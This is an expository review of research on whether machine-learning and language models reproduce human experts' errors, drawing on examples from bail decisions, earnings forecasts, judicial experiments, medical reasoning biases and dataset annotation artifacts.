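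Judges were more predictable in some cases than in others. They treated low-risk defendants alike, but the predicted chance of jail varied widely among high-risk defendants. Some of their worst decisions were therefore partly random, and a model of their decisions can average out that randomness. Models can copy errors more easily where judges follow a simple rule. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes earlier UK research that found judges deciding bail relied on a few cues, applied in a consistent order. If one of those cues is misleading, a model of the decisions will learn to rely on it too.

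Such a model might copy racial disparities. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated that about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York came from the release decisions rather than from differences in the risk of misconduct. A model trained on those decisions could learn part of the disparity even without data on race, because other recorded details correlate with race. Kleinberg and colleagues found that decisions based on predicted outcomes need not have the same effect. Their model reduced missed court dates by 23% without changing the jailing rate, even when each racial group's share of the jail population was capped at its share of all defendants.

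### The selective labels problem

Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released, or how the rejected applicants in Cowgill's study would have done at interview. This is called the selective labels problem. Researchers cannot tell which jailed defendants the judge was wrong to jail, so they cannot count case by case the errors that a judge and a model share.

The comparison in the table avoids the problem because it simulates only additional jailings. Every defendant a model selected for jail had actually been released, so the records show whether that person missed a court date. The method does assume that the most lenient judges were not unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the records. If they were, the people they released would be safer than their records suggested. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this assumption by training a model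 only on defendants released by the lenient judges and applying it to those released by stricter ones. Its predictions were accurate for both groups.

A policy that also releases people whom judges had jailed is harder to evaluate. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed at first that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, releasing people in order of predicted risk would cut missed court dates by about 25% at the same jailing rate, or cut jailing by about 42% with no more missed court dates. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, judges jailed every young defendant with a gang tattoo, such defendants were especially likely to abscond, and the records did not mention tattoos. Estimates based on the released young defendants would then understate the risk of releasing the jailed ones.

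The researchers therefore calculated a worst case, assuming that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court if released. The two gains shrank to about 14% and 19%. Most of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose behavior after release was therefore on record. The researchers found similar results for 151,461 defendants charged with serious crimes in 40 large urban counties, where most judges also had to consider the risk of a new crime. There too, a model of the judges did better than the judges.

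A common correction for missing outcomes gives extra weight to similar cases whose outcomes are known. If judges release one in ten defendants of some kind, a researcher can count each released defendant ten times. The correction fails when judges release no defendants of that kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this problem is likely wherever experts are confident, because they may then decide every case of a certain kind the same way. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) also cautions that every available method for filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

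Inconsistent judges are useful to anyone who trains a model on outcomes. New York judges released many high-risk defendants, so the records include how such people behaved after release. Noise in recruiters' choices similarly helped the hiring algorithm that Cowgill studied. Outcomes are still missing for defendants who were not released. A developer could avoid this gap by training on the judges' decisions, which exist for every defendant, but the model would then learn the judges' systematic errors.

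### Stock analysts' optimism

A company's earnings become public whatever an analyst predicted, so earnings forecasts can always be checked against the result. These forecasts have a well-known bias. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that they overestimated earnings per share on average, and were still about 10% too high a month before the announcement. The bias was smaller for large companies. Possible reasons include psychology and incentives, since many analysts work for institutions that profit from rising markets.

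The bias also appears in analysts' written reports. In *Numerical Claim Detection in Finance* (2024), more optimistic reports tended to precede earnings that fell short of expectations. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) tested whether the way executives present results is a cause, using a language model to rewrite their presentations with the same figures but a different emphasis. It found that analysts overreacted to optimism and underreacted to risk.

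Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, tested whether language models adopt the opinions of analysts whose reports they read. They collected 8,868 reports, each of which opened with a rating of a company's shares. Of these ratings, 6,410 were bullish and only 26 were bearish. Hu and Zhao then classified the shares by their later performance, labelling 30% of them bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish. They designed the classification to be balanced, so it does not show what share of ratings should have been bullish. But analysts who could recognise poor prospects, and were willing to report them, would have given more than 26 bearish ratings.

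The researchers asked 18 models for their own ratings, with and without the sentence in each report that gave the analyst's rating. Including the sentence raised agreement with the analyst from 87% to 95% of reports for OpenAI's GPT-5, and from 80% to 91% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Models also tended to follow false ratings that the researchers inserted, even though the rest of the report contradicted them. A false rating contains no information about the company, so this is direct evidence of copying.

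When the models could see the analyst's rating, their ratings and the analysts' each matched later returns only about 33% of the time, whereas rating every company neutral would have scored 40%. Without the analyst's rating, some models did better than the analysts and others did worse. Removing strongly opinionated sentences from the reports improved accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, especially for small models. The models took these errors from the reports they were given, not from their training labels, so the errors are not inherited in the strict sense. An analyst would still find them hard to catch, having already made the same errors.

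A company's own reports are a less opinionated source for a model to start from. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 fairly small language models quarterly reports filed by US companies between 2001 and 2024, along with financial rankings and a summary of analysts' forecasts. When the models forecast the next quarter's earnings directly, their forecasts were slightly pessimistic, falling on average at the 43rd percentile of the analysts' forecasts. The models did not consistently beat individual analysts.

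The researchers then asked the models to adjust the analysts' average forecast instead of forecasting from scratch. The share of the models' forecasts that fell within the analysts' range rose from 41% to 60%, but their average error against reported earnings also rose. A developer who judged the models by their resemblance to professionals would have chosen the less accurate method. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, found a similar mismatch in earnings forecasts by OpenAI's GPT. The model's attention to different parts of a company's announcement followed a consistent, human-like pattern, but that pattern did not always go with greater accuracy.

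### Language models as economic forecasters

Some researchers want a language model to resemble professional forecasters, for instance as a cheap substitute for a survey. LeCompte, in *Mimicking Economic Expertise with LLMs*, describes a 2024 project by Hansen, Horton and colleagues that used language models to simulate the members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists in the United States. A perfect simulation would also reproduce the economists' mistakes. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) compares a small model's forecasts of 14 economic quantities, based on *Wall Street Journal* articles, with survey responses from professional forecasters and individual investors. Agreement with a survey cannot show whether the model and the respondents were right or made the same mistakes.

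*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) found that ChatGPT and Claude tended to extrapolate when forecasting stock returns, expecting shares that had recently done well to keep doing well. Their forecasts were also higher on average than both past returns and the returns that followed. Princeton (2026), summarizing this research, notes that people are known to make such errors in the same settings. But ChatGPT was much better than company executives at judging how uncertain its forecasts were, so it did not reproduce the full pattern of human error.

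Real markets make it hard to know what the best possible forecast was. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) avoids this by using artificial series of numbers, in which each value depends on the last:

xₜ = ρ·xₜ₋₁ + random noise

The persistence ρ determines how quickly the series returns to its average, which is 0 here. If ρ is 0.5 and the latest value is 10, the best forecast is 5 for the next value and 2.5 for the one after. People tend to expect more persistence than there is, and might forecast 8 instead of 5 for the next value. The researchers showed models 40 values, asked them to forecast the next two, and calculated the persistence implied by their answers.

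GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, large models from 2023 and 2024, made close to the best possible forecasts one step ahead, while smaller models from the same companies made human-like errors. When forecasting further ahead, the large models made human-like errors too. Nobody gave the models forecasters' answers to copy in this experiment, so any imitation must have come from their earlier training. The errors may also be similar without any imitation, because both people and models use a simple rule, such as repeating the latest value, when a calculation becomes difficult.

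Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, weakened language models' tendency to extrapolate by training them on examples with the rational forecast as the target. In earlier work, instructions in the prompt had done little to reduce this bias. The improvement from fine-tuning does not show that human forecasts caused the bias. To test that, researchers would also need to train a copy of the same model on people's forecasts for the same series.

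### Forecasts of world events

Language models can also estimate the chance of events such as an election result or a ceasefire. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested these estimates for bias without waiting for the events. A model that gives a good outcome a 60% chance of happening should give it a 40% chance of not happening. If the two answers don't add up to 100%, the difference can show whether the model leans towards optimism or pessimism. Of the 16 models tested, 14 leaned towards optimism, as people tend to, and the other two, both from Anthropic, towards pessimism.

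Copying from human writing does not fully explain this pattern. The researchers compared the same models before and after alignment training, in which developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from text. This training reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models and increased optimism in all four pairs of Llama models. The test also measures only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so a model could pass it and still be wrong about the world.

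Across many events, a model's forecasting errors will correlate strongly with those of a human crowd even if neither has made a mistake, because chance affects both in the same way. If both give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, each has an error of 0.7, even though 70% may have been exactly right. It is better to compare their forecasts over groups of similar events. If the crowd gives a certain kind of event a 10% chance and only 5% of them happen, the crowd has a systematic error, and a model that also answers 10% shares that error.

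Suppose a crowd gives a 10% chance to events that happen 5% of the time. A model trained to match the crowd's forecasts would learn to answer 10%, while one trained on the outcomes of enough events would learn to answer 5%. With only 100 such events, the share that happened would typically differ from 5% by about two percentage points by chance. Human forecasts are therefore tempting training targets when few outcomes are known, because each forecast gives more information than a yes or no.

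A model can also match a crowd's accuracy by finding its published forecast and repeating it. A tester can guard against this by hiding the crowd's forecast or replacing it with a false one, as Hu and Zhao did with analysts' ratings. The tester can also average the model's forecast with the crowd's. If the model has only copied the crowd, the average will be no more accurate than the crowd alone.

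### When the outcome is a poor target

Training on outcomes avoids experts' errors only if the outcome measures what matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for programmes offering extra care to people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted patients' future healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. But in the United States, Black patients often have considerably lower healthcare costs than equally ill white patients. The algorithm could therefore predict costs correctly and still put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients, even if doctors had diagnosed everyone correctly.

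De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed learning from experts' consistent decisions partly in response to this kind of problem. Usually only one expert has judged each case, so the researchers estimate consistency indirectly. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases where it gives one decision a very high probability, for example above 95%. Some of these predictions may reflect the habits of a single person, such as a hotline worker who takes most of the night calls. The researchers therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more, and keep only the cases where the prediction doesn't depend mainly on a few experts. For those cases, a final model learns from the experts' decisions instead of the recorded outcomes.

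They tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline. The combined method was significantly more precise on cases that call workers had treated as high-risk but a model trained to predict foster care had not. It can also learn from experts about cases for which no outcome exists, which fills a gap left by selective labels. Judges in the New York bail records were consistent about low-risk defendants and inconsistent about high-risk ones, so the method would probably rely on outcomes for many of the decisions they made badly.

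However, the method makes matters worse when the experts agree on a wrong answer. Suppose hotline workers receive 1,000 calls of a kind they almost always consider harmless, but the child is at risk in 200 of them. The workers investigate 30 calls, chosen more or less at random, and find six children at risk. Because they dismissed 97% of the calls, the method treats their judgement as reliable and trains the model on it instead of on the outcomes of the 30 investigations. The final model dismisses every such call and misses all 200 children, six more than the workers did.

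De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the consistent decisions treat demographic groups differently, but acknowledge that this check is not conclusive. It would miss an error that affected every group equally. Investigating a random sample of the dismissed calls would reveal such an error, but the agency would have to spend time on families that nearly all its workers consider safe.

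## Experiments on human bias repeated with language models

In pretraining, a language model such as GPT-4 learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes court opinions, medical textbooks and many other kinds of writing, rather than just one agency's decisions or one panel's diagnoses. Its developers then fine-tune it on example answers and people's ratings. Nobody can list all the expert judgements it has absorbed, so researchers cannot simply replace them with better ones and retrain it.

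Researchers borrow experiments from psychology. Suppose a psychologist tells one group of doctors that 90% of patients survive an operation and another group that 10% die. If 80% of the first group recommend the operation and 50% of the second do, the wording has an effect of 30 percentage points. A researcher can put the same two versions to a language model many times. If the model recommends the operation 60% of the time with the first wording and 55% with the second, its bias is in the same direction but a sixth of the size. Similarly, researchers in finance have found that ChatGPT tends to extrapolate from past share returns.

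This design needs no reference standard, because the two versions describe the same facts and should get the same answer. But it measures averages over many responses, so it cannot show whether a model and a doctor would be wrong about the same patients.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real case from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he directed this support specifically at the crimes. Some judges received an earlier ruling that such proof was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the others received a ruling that required it. The researchers also varied the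 defendant. In one version he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons. In a follow-up, *Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn gave the case to 91 law students, who followed the precedent and largely ignored the defendant.

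Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. Their comparisons imply the following shares of decisions that upheld the conviction:

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
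| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The precedent for reversal lowered the share of convictions GPT-4o upheld from 98% to 76%. GPT-4o did not reproduce the judges' bias toward the sympathetic defendant. It upheld 90% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 84% of the unsympathetic defendant's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The judges upheld 56% and 93%, a somewhat smaller gap than Spamann and Klöhn reported.

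The judges' figures are uncertain because only about eight judges saw each version. Their indifference to precedent is better established, since *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) again found no precedent effect among 299 judges in seven countries. The model's 100 decisions show how consistently one model responds, much as repeated questions to one judge would, but they are weak evidence of how other models would decide.

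Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o often mentioned the defendant's good conduct but treated it as irrelevant, and its decisions still showed no sympathy effect. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, someone who holds that policy and morality, as well as rules, influence judges, it used policy arguments to justify the same result. Only one prompt produced a sympathy effect, and it was the reverse of the judges' bias. When asked as a legal scholar whether the trial court had been right, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often if the defendant was sympathetic than if the defendant was not.

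Posner and Saran's main explanation is that GPT-4o learned the "official story" of judging, in which judges apply rules and have little discretion. Judges' opinions give legal reasons and leave out sympathy, so a model trained on them gets little direct evidence that sympathy influences decisions. By contrast, the model of bail judges that Kleinberg and colleagues built learned from the decisions themselves. However, opinions also record who won, so a language model could in principle learn that sympathetic parties win more often than the stated reasons suggest. Posner and Saran's other explanation is that developers train their models to respect the law, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

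### Newer models on legal cases

In the published version of the study, *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran ran the same appeal on six more models, each at two temperature settings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the precedent and showed no sympathy effect. Meta's Llama 4 Scout showed both precedent and sympathy effects. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 favoured the sympathetic defendant at one temperature but not at the other, where it also tended to rule against the precedent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant at one temperature and showed no sympathy effect at the other. So the bias did not steadily grow or shrink as models improved.

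Posner and Saran suggest that some newer models showed a sympathy effect because they could read the full case file. The file was too long for GPT-4o, so the researchers gave it summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, which may have left out subtle cues. But the details that made the defendant sympathetic appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word, so something else must explain the differences between models.

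Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a claim for injuries in a car accident. The injured woman's pain and suffering, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life were worth $750,000, but Kansas capped such awards at $250,000. Some judges had to apply a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident governs, and others a looser standard that the researchers thought favored the law of the state where both parties lived. The experiment found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no effect of sympathy for either party.

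Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to eight models:

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| Judges | 52% |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as the judges but had a different error pattern. It followed the standard every time and never followed the rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the parties lived. The judges followed the rule more often than the standard, although this difference was not statistically significant.

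The judges tended to avoid the cap, applying it in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%. Only 18% of them followed the standard when it pointed to Kansas and the injured woman was the more sympathetic party. Posner and Saran think many judges considered it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick also tended to avoid the cap, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

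Judges put their hostility to damage caps in writing, unlike their sympathy for a defendant, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps on awards of this kind. That would explain why some models reproduced this bias while GPT-4o did not reproduce the judges' sympathy in the war crimes case, though Posner and Saran offer the link to training data only as a possibility. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were presumably trained on many of the same opinions, so that training does not make the bias inevitable.

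Some of the judges' departures from the law may not have been mistakes. Posner and Saran argue that the looser standard allows a judge to choose the place of the accident for good reasons. If so, the 52% understates how often the judges decided correctly, and the gap between judges and models is smaller than it looks.

### Anchors and prestige in court

In a German experiment published by Englich and colleagues in 2006, legal professionals threw a pair of dice before proposing a sentence for shoplifting. Those who threw a total of 3 proposed 5.28 months on average, and those who threw a 9 proposed 7.81 months. This is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts a judgement towards it.

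Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted the experiment for Jev, a model that chooses between given answers and returns probabilities instead of writing text. Its answers implied an average sentence of 6.25 months when the dice total was 3 and 6.55 months when it was 9. This shift was in the same direction as the professionals' but about an eighth of the size. The comparison is not exact, because the professionals threw the dice themselves while Jev read one sentence about them. Jev also chose from a scale of 3 to 9 months, which limited how far any anchor could shift its answers.

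*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested several other biases on five models from 2025, with ten valid responses per case where the models would answer. Some effects were smaller than in people. In earlier research, the likelihood of a death sentence was 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale when the expert witness was moderately rather than highly prestigious. In the four models that answered, it was 0.1 to 0.6 points higher. In real discrimination cases, a prestigious company had to pay about three times as much as an ordinary one, compared with 1.6 to 3.0 times as much in the models' decisions.

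People also rate someone as more moral after learning that the person was the victim of a wrong, even a minor one. This effect was mostly larger in the models, whose ratings rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 points for humans. People rated the victim of a sexual assault 0.9 points lower if she had at first consented to intimacy. The models showed no such penalty, but this is weak evidence that they lack the bias, because ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the woman the maximum score of 9 in every version, including the one in which nothing happened to her, and three of the five models would not rate the assault without prior consent. Liu took the human figures from separate studies with different wording, so the human and model effects are only roughly comparable in size.

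### Medical advice

*Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on clinical cases designed to reveal ten biases, and compared the answers with earlier results from clinicians. GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of responses when the case gave the patient's chances of survival, but in 12% when it gave the equivalent chances of death.

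The order of information also affected the model's diagnoses. It always listed a blood clot in the lungs as a possible diagnosis when the case description began with the patient coughing up blood, but did so in only 26% of responses when the description began with the patient's chronic lung disease. The model also showed hindsight bias. It called the same emergency treatment inappropriate 85% of the time if the patient died and never if the patient recovered, although the doctor could not have known the outcome.

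These biases were in the same direction as people's and, as Wang and Redelmeier found, could be larger than those of practising clinicians. However, the model correctly allowed for false positives when it interpreted a screening test for a virus, which people often fail to do. That calculation is a standard exercise in statistics courses, so the model's training data may have included many worked examples.

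In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) tested whether a model would correct its biases when warned to keep them in mind, as it might if it had merely overlooked them. The model's answers became about 50% longer and discussed bias far more often, but overall bias fell by only about 7%, and none of the ten biases disappeared.

PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes the models in the 2024 study as reflecting the imperfect human data they learned from. That may be right, but the study only compared the models' behaviour with clinicians' and did not vary the models' training data.

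The evidence that a model has copied a human error is stronger when the error is a specific false belief. In *Large Language Models Propagate Race-Based Medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Some questions were about misconceptions that earlier research had found among medical students and trainees. All four models gave race-based answers at least some of the time, for example by adjusting estimates of kidney function or lung capacity for Black patients.

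The kidney adjustment comes from formulas that doctors used for years. A widely used 2009 formula multiplied the estimate of kidney function by 1.159 if the patient was Black, partly on the theory that Black people have more muscle. This raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, for example. In the United States, patients generally start to accrue waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so the adjustment could delay a transplant. A 2021 revision removed race from the formula, but older textbooks and articles still contain the earlier version.

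A model could develop a framing effect without training on text about one, but it is very unlikely to produce a race adjustment that matches an abandoned medical formula by chance. In theory, such an error can persist after the formula is replaced, for as long as the old formula is more common than the new one in the training text. Developers can correct known errors like this with further training, so these 2023 results do not show how current models would answer.

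### When a match or a mismatch misleads

Testing a model on a famous experiment can make it look less biased than it is. In a classic probability problem, people read a description of a person and decide whether that person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and also be an activist. Many choose the second option, though it cannot be more likely than the first. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 responses. When Imperatrice and colleagues changed the description but kept the same logic, Jev was wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 versions of the problem, it made this error in 54% of responses.

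Recognition does not explain all of Jev's good results, since Jev also solved adapted versions of several trick questions every time. But a tester who used only the original probability problem would have concluded that Jev lacked the bias.

To check whether GPT-5 had recognised the car accident experiment, Posner and Saran gave it the full materials and asked which academic paper they came from. It could not name the right one, and several times wrongly credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Its decisions also stayed the same when they told the model it was taking part in an experiment. These checks make recall an unlikely explanation for the perfect score, although a model can be influenced by a text it cannot identify.

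Counting only a model's final answers can also hide a bias. In the original version of a well-known problem, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the wording changes from lives saved to lives lost, the share who choose the certain outcome falls from 72% to 22%. In Jev's responses, that share fell only from 100% to 97%, but the average probability Jev gave the gamble rose by 34 points. In an adapted version, changing gains to losses lowered that probability by 11 points. If Jev had learned a general human tendency, the probability should have moved in the same direction both times.

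A model's errors can also resemble people's without being learned from them. In another of Jev's tasks, a choice between two safety programmes, reversing the order of the options lowered the share of correct answers from 99.6% to 65.6%. People are sensitive to order too, but language models process options in sequence, which can affect their choices whether or not anyone in the training text made the same mistake.

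Differences in working conditions can likewise make people look more biased than models. The judges had about an hour for the war crimes appeal and 50 minutes for the car accident case. In the appeal, three of the 31 judges reversed the conviction after writing reasons for upholding it, which GPT-4o never did. These look like random errors made in a hurry, and a model with no deadline would be unlikely to make them, regardless of its training data.

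Finally, a model may show a bias because its training data included descriptions of that bias, such as articles in psychology journals. Experiments with prompts offer some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Telling GPT-4o that sympathy sways judges did not produce the effect in its decisions, and warning a model about medical biases barely reduced them. However, a sentence in a prompt may have much less influence than thousands of articles in training.

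### Where in training a bias arises

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is one way to locate the source of a bias. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found stronger biases in fine-tuned models, which made the fine-tuning data a likely source. But the paper left open whether fine-tuning had created the biases or only brought out tendencies learned in pretraining.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data between models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own original fine-tuning dataset and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times to allow for chance, which gave 12 fine-tuned models. Biases should be similar among models that shared a dataset if the biases came from the fine-tuning data, or among models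 built from the same pretrained model if the biases came from pretraining.

For each of 32 biases, the researchers compared a model's answers to a neutral question and to one with a biasing element, such as an irrelevant number. They turned the difference into a score between −1 and 1, where a positive score means a bias in the human direction. They then grouped the 12 models in different ways and measured how clearly the groups' scores separated. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, grouping by the model each was fine-tuned from scored 0.10, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03, and random groups scored 0.01.

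The swap had a similar result for two biases that the researchers chose because the original fine-tuned models differed on them. One was a preference for guaranteed outcomes, on which OLMo scored −0.13 and T5 scored 0.17. The other was a tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable, on which OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 still had positive ones.

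Itzhak and colleagues concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning adjusts them. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. This is compatible with the earlier finding that fine-tuning strengthens biases, since fine-tuning can strengthen a bias that pretraining created. The groups were loose, though, and a score of 0.10 leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. The models were also small and are now old, and developers today fine-tune far more extensively.

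The experiment does not show that human writing caused the biases either. OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they also differ in size and internal design, and any of these differences could have shaped their biases. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to pretrain two copies of the same model, one with the suspect writing and one without it. This would be the counterpart of the label swap in Hekler and colleagues' skin cancer experiment. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different collections of text but rejected the idea as too expensive.

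## Audits of annotated data and the models trained on it

Pretraining text is too large to relabel, but developers also train models on smaller collections of answers they pay people to supply. Researchers can audit such a collection by finding out who supplied the answers and what instructions they received, then checking whether the annotators' habits reappear in the trained model.

### How a workforce comes to share a habit

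An annotation project usually starts with a codebook, a written guide to what each label means. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives the example of a codebook for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. A plan to prepare for "the tutorial" scores 0, and a plan to prepare for Friday's tutorial by reading all five assigned articles scores 2. Several annotators usually label at least some of the same items, so the developer can measure how often they agree and take a majority vote. In a pilot study for this task, agreement among four annotators exceeded 0.85.

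Annotators can agree often even when the codebook is wrong. If it required a score of 2 for any goal that mentioned a date, they might agree even more often, but they would all score the same goals incorrectly.

The question that annotators answer can have a similar effect. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was the standard test of image recognition for most of the 2010s. Its makers searched the internet for pictures of each class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that annotators then only had to say whether that one class was present, and that the makers produced the training and test images in the same way. One photograph of a school bus has the label "passenger car". An annotator asked whether it showed a passenger car might have said yes, even if they would have chosen "school bus" from a list.

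The choice of annotators also matters. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that people who do not speak African American English are over-represented among Mechanical Turk workers. It also cites earlier research in which experts and crowd workers showed similar biases when labelling hate speech, so hiring experts may not solve the problem.

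### Models that learned their annotators' quirks

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether identifying the annotator who wrote each example improves the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 language model. Adding a code for the annotator raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. A 1.7-point rise on the third dataset, CommonsenseQA, could have been due to chance.

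They then tested the model on annotators whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for five groups of new annotators than on a random selection of questions. To check whether those annotators had simply written harder questions, the researchers took the most productive annotators one at a time, moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions into the training data, and tested the model on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so much of the drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with the annotators. MNLI, which had many more examples and annotators, showed little change.

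These annotators wrote the questions and also marked the right answers, so the model may have learned their phrasing rather than their mistakes. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, which made that person's style easy to learn.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found that models had learned quirks of ImageNet's labelling procedure. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label. The researchers had five people judge the possible labels for each image, and accepted every label that fitted. They then calculated how often an "unbiased oracle", which picks at random from a picture's correct labels, would match the original label. For pictures labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the oracle would match it 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models of the day matched it 71.1% of the time.

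The models must have used some clue to which of the correct labels ImageNet's makers had chosen. A search for "desktop computer" may return different pictures from a search for "monitor", for example in which object is most prominent. Choosing the label for the most prominent object would be reasonable, so not all of the models' advantage over the oracle reflects a flaw. But gains in accuracy on the original labels had become a poorer guide to gains on the new ones. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new labels, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half.

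The same models also avoided many of the labels' errors. When one of the best models disagreed with the original label and only one of the two was right, the model was right more often. Networks can average out scattered mistakes, as in the experiments with random labels, while still learning a convention used throughout the collection.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's test images again and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Scoring against the new labels raised the accuracy of models trained on labelled images by at most 1.2 points, and that of language models that accept images by 5 to 6 points. If the first group had learned some of ImageNet's mistakes, correcting the labels would lose them some points as well as gain them some, which would explain the difference. The two groups differ in many other ways, so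 this is only indirect evidence of copying.

### Hate speech labels and dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one. The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and applied both to millions of other tweets:

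| What the classifier did | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: called a tweet offensive when annotators had not | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: called a tweet abusive when annotators had not | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive" for other tweets | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Average probability of "abusive" for other tweets | 24.6% | 11.4% |

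The false alarms in the first two rows are tweets that the annotators had judged inoffensive. The classifiers departed from those labels by overgeneralising from other tweets. In the smaller collection, the classifier was still 94.3% accurate on African American English because annotators had labelled nearly all of those tweets offensive; the figures imply that at most about 12% were not. With so few counterexamples, a classifier could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offence.

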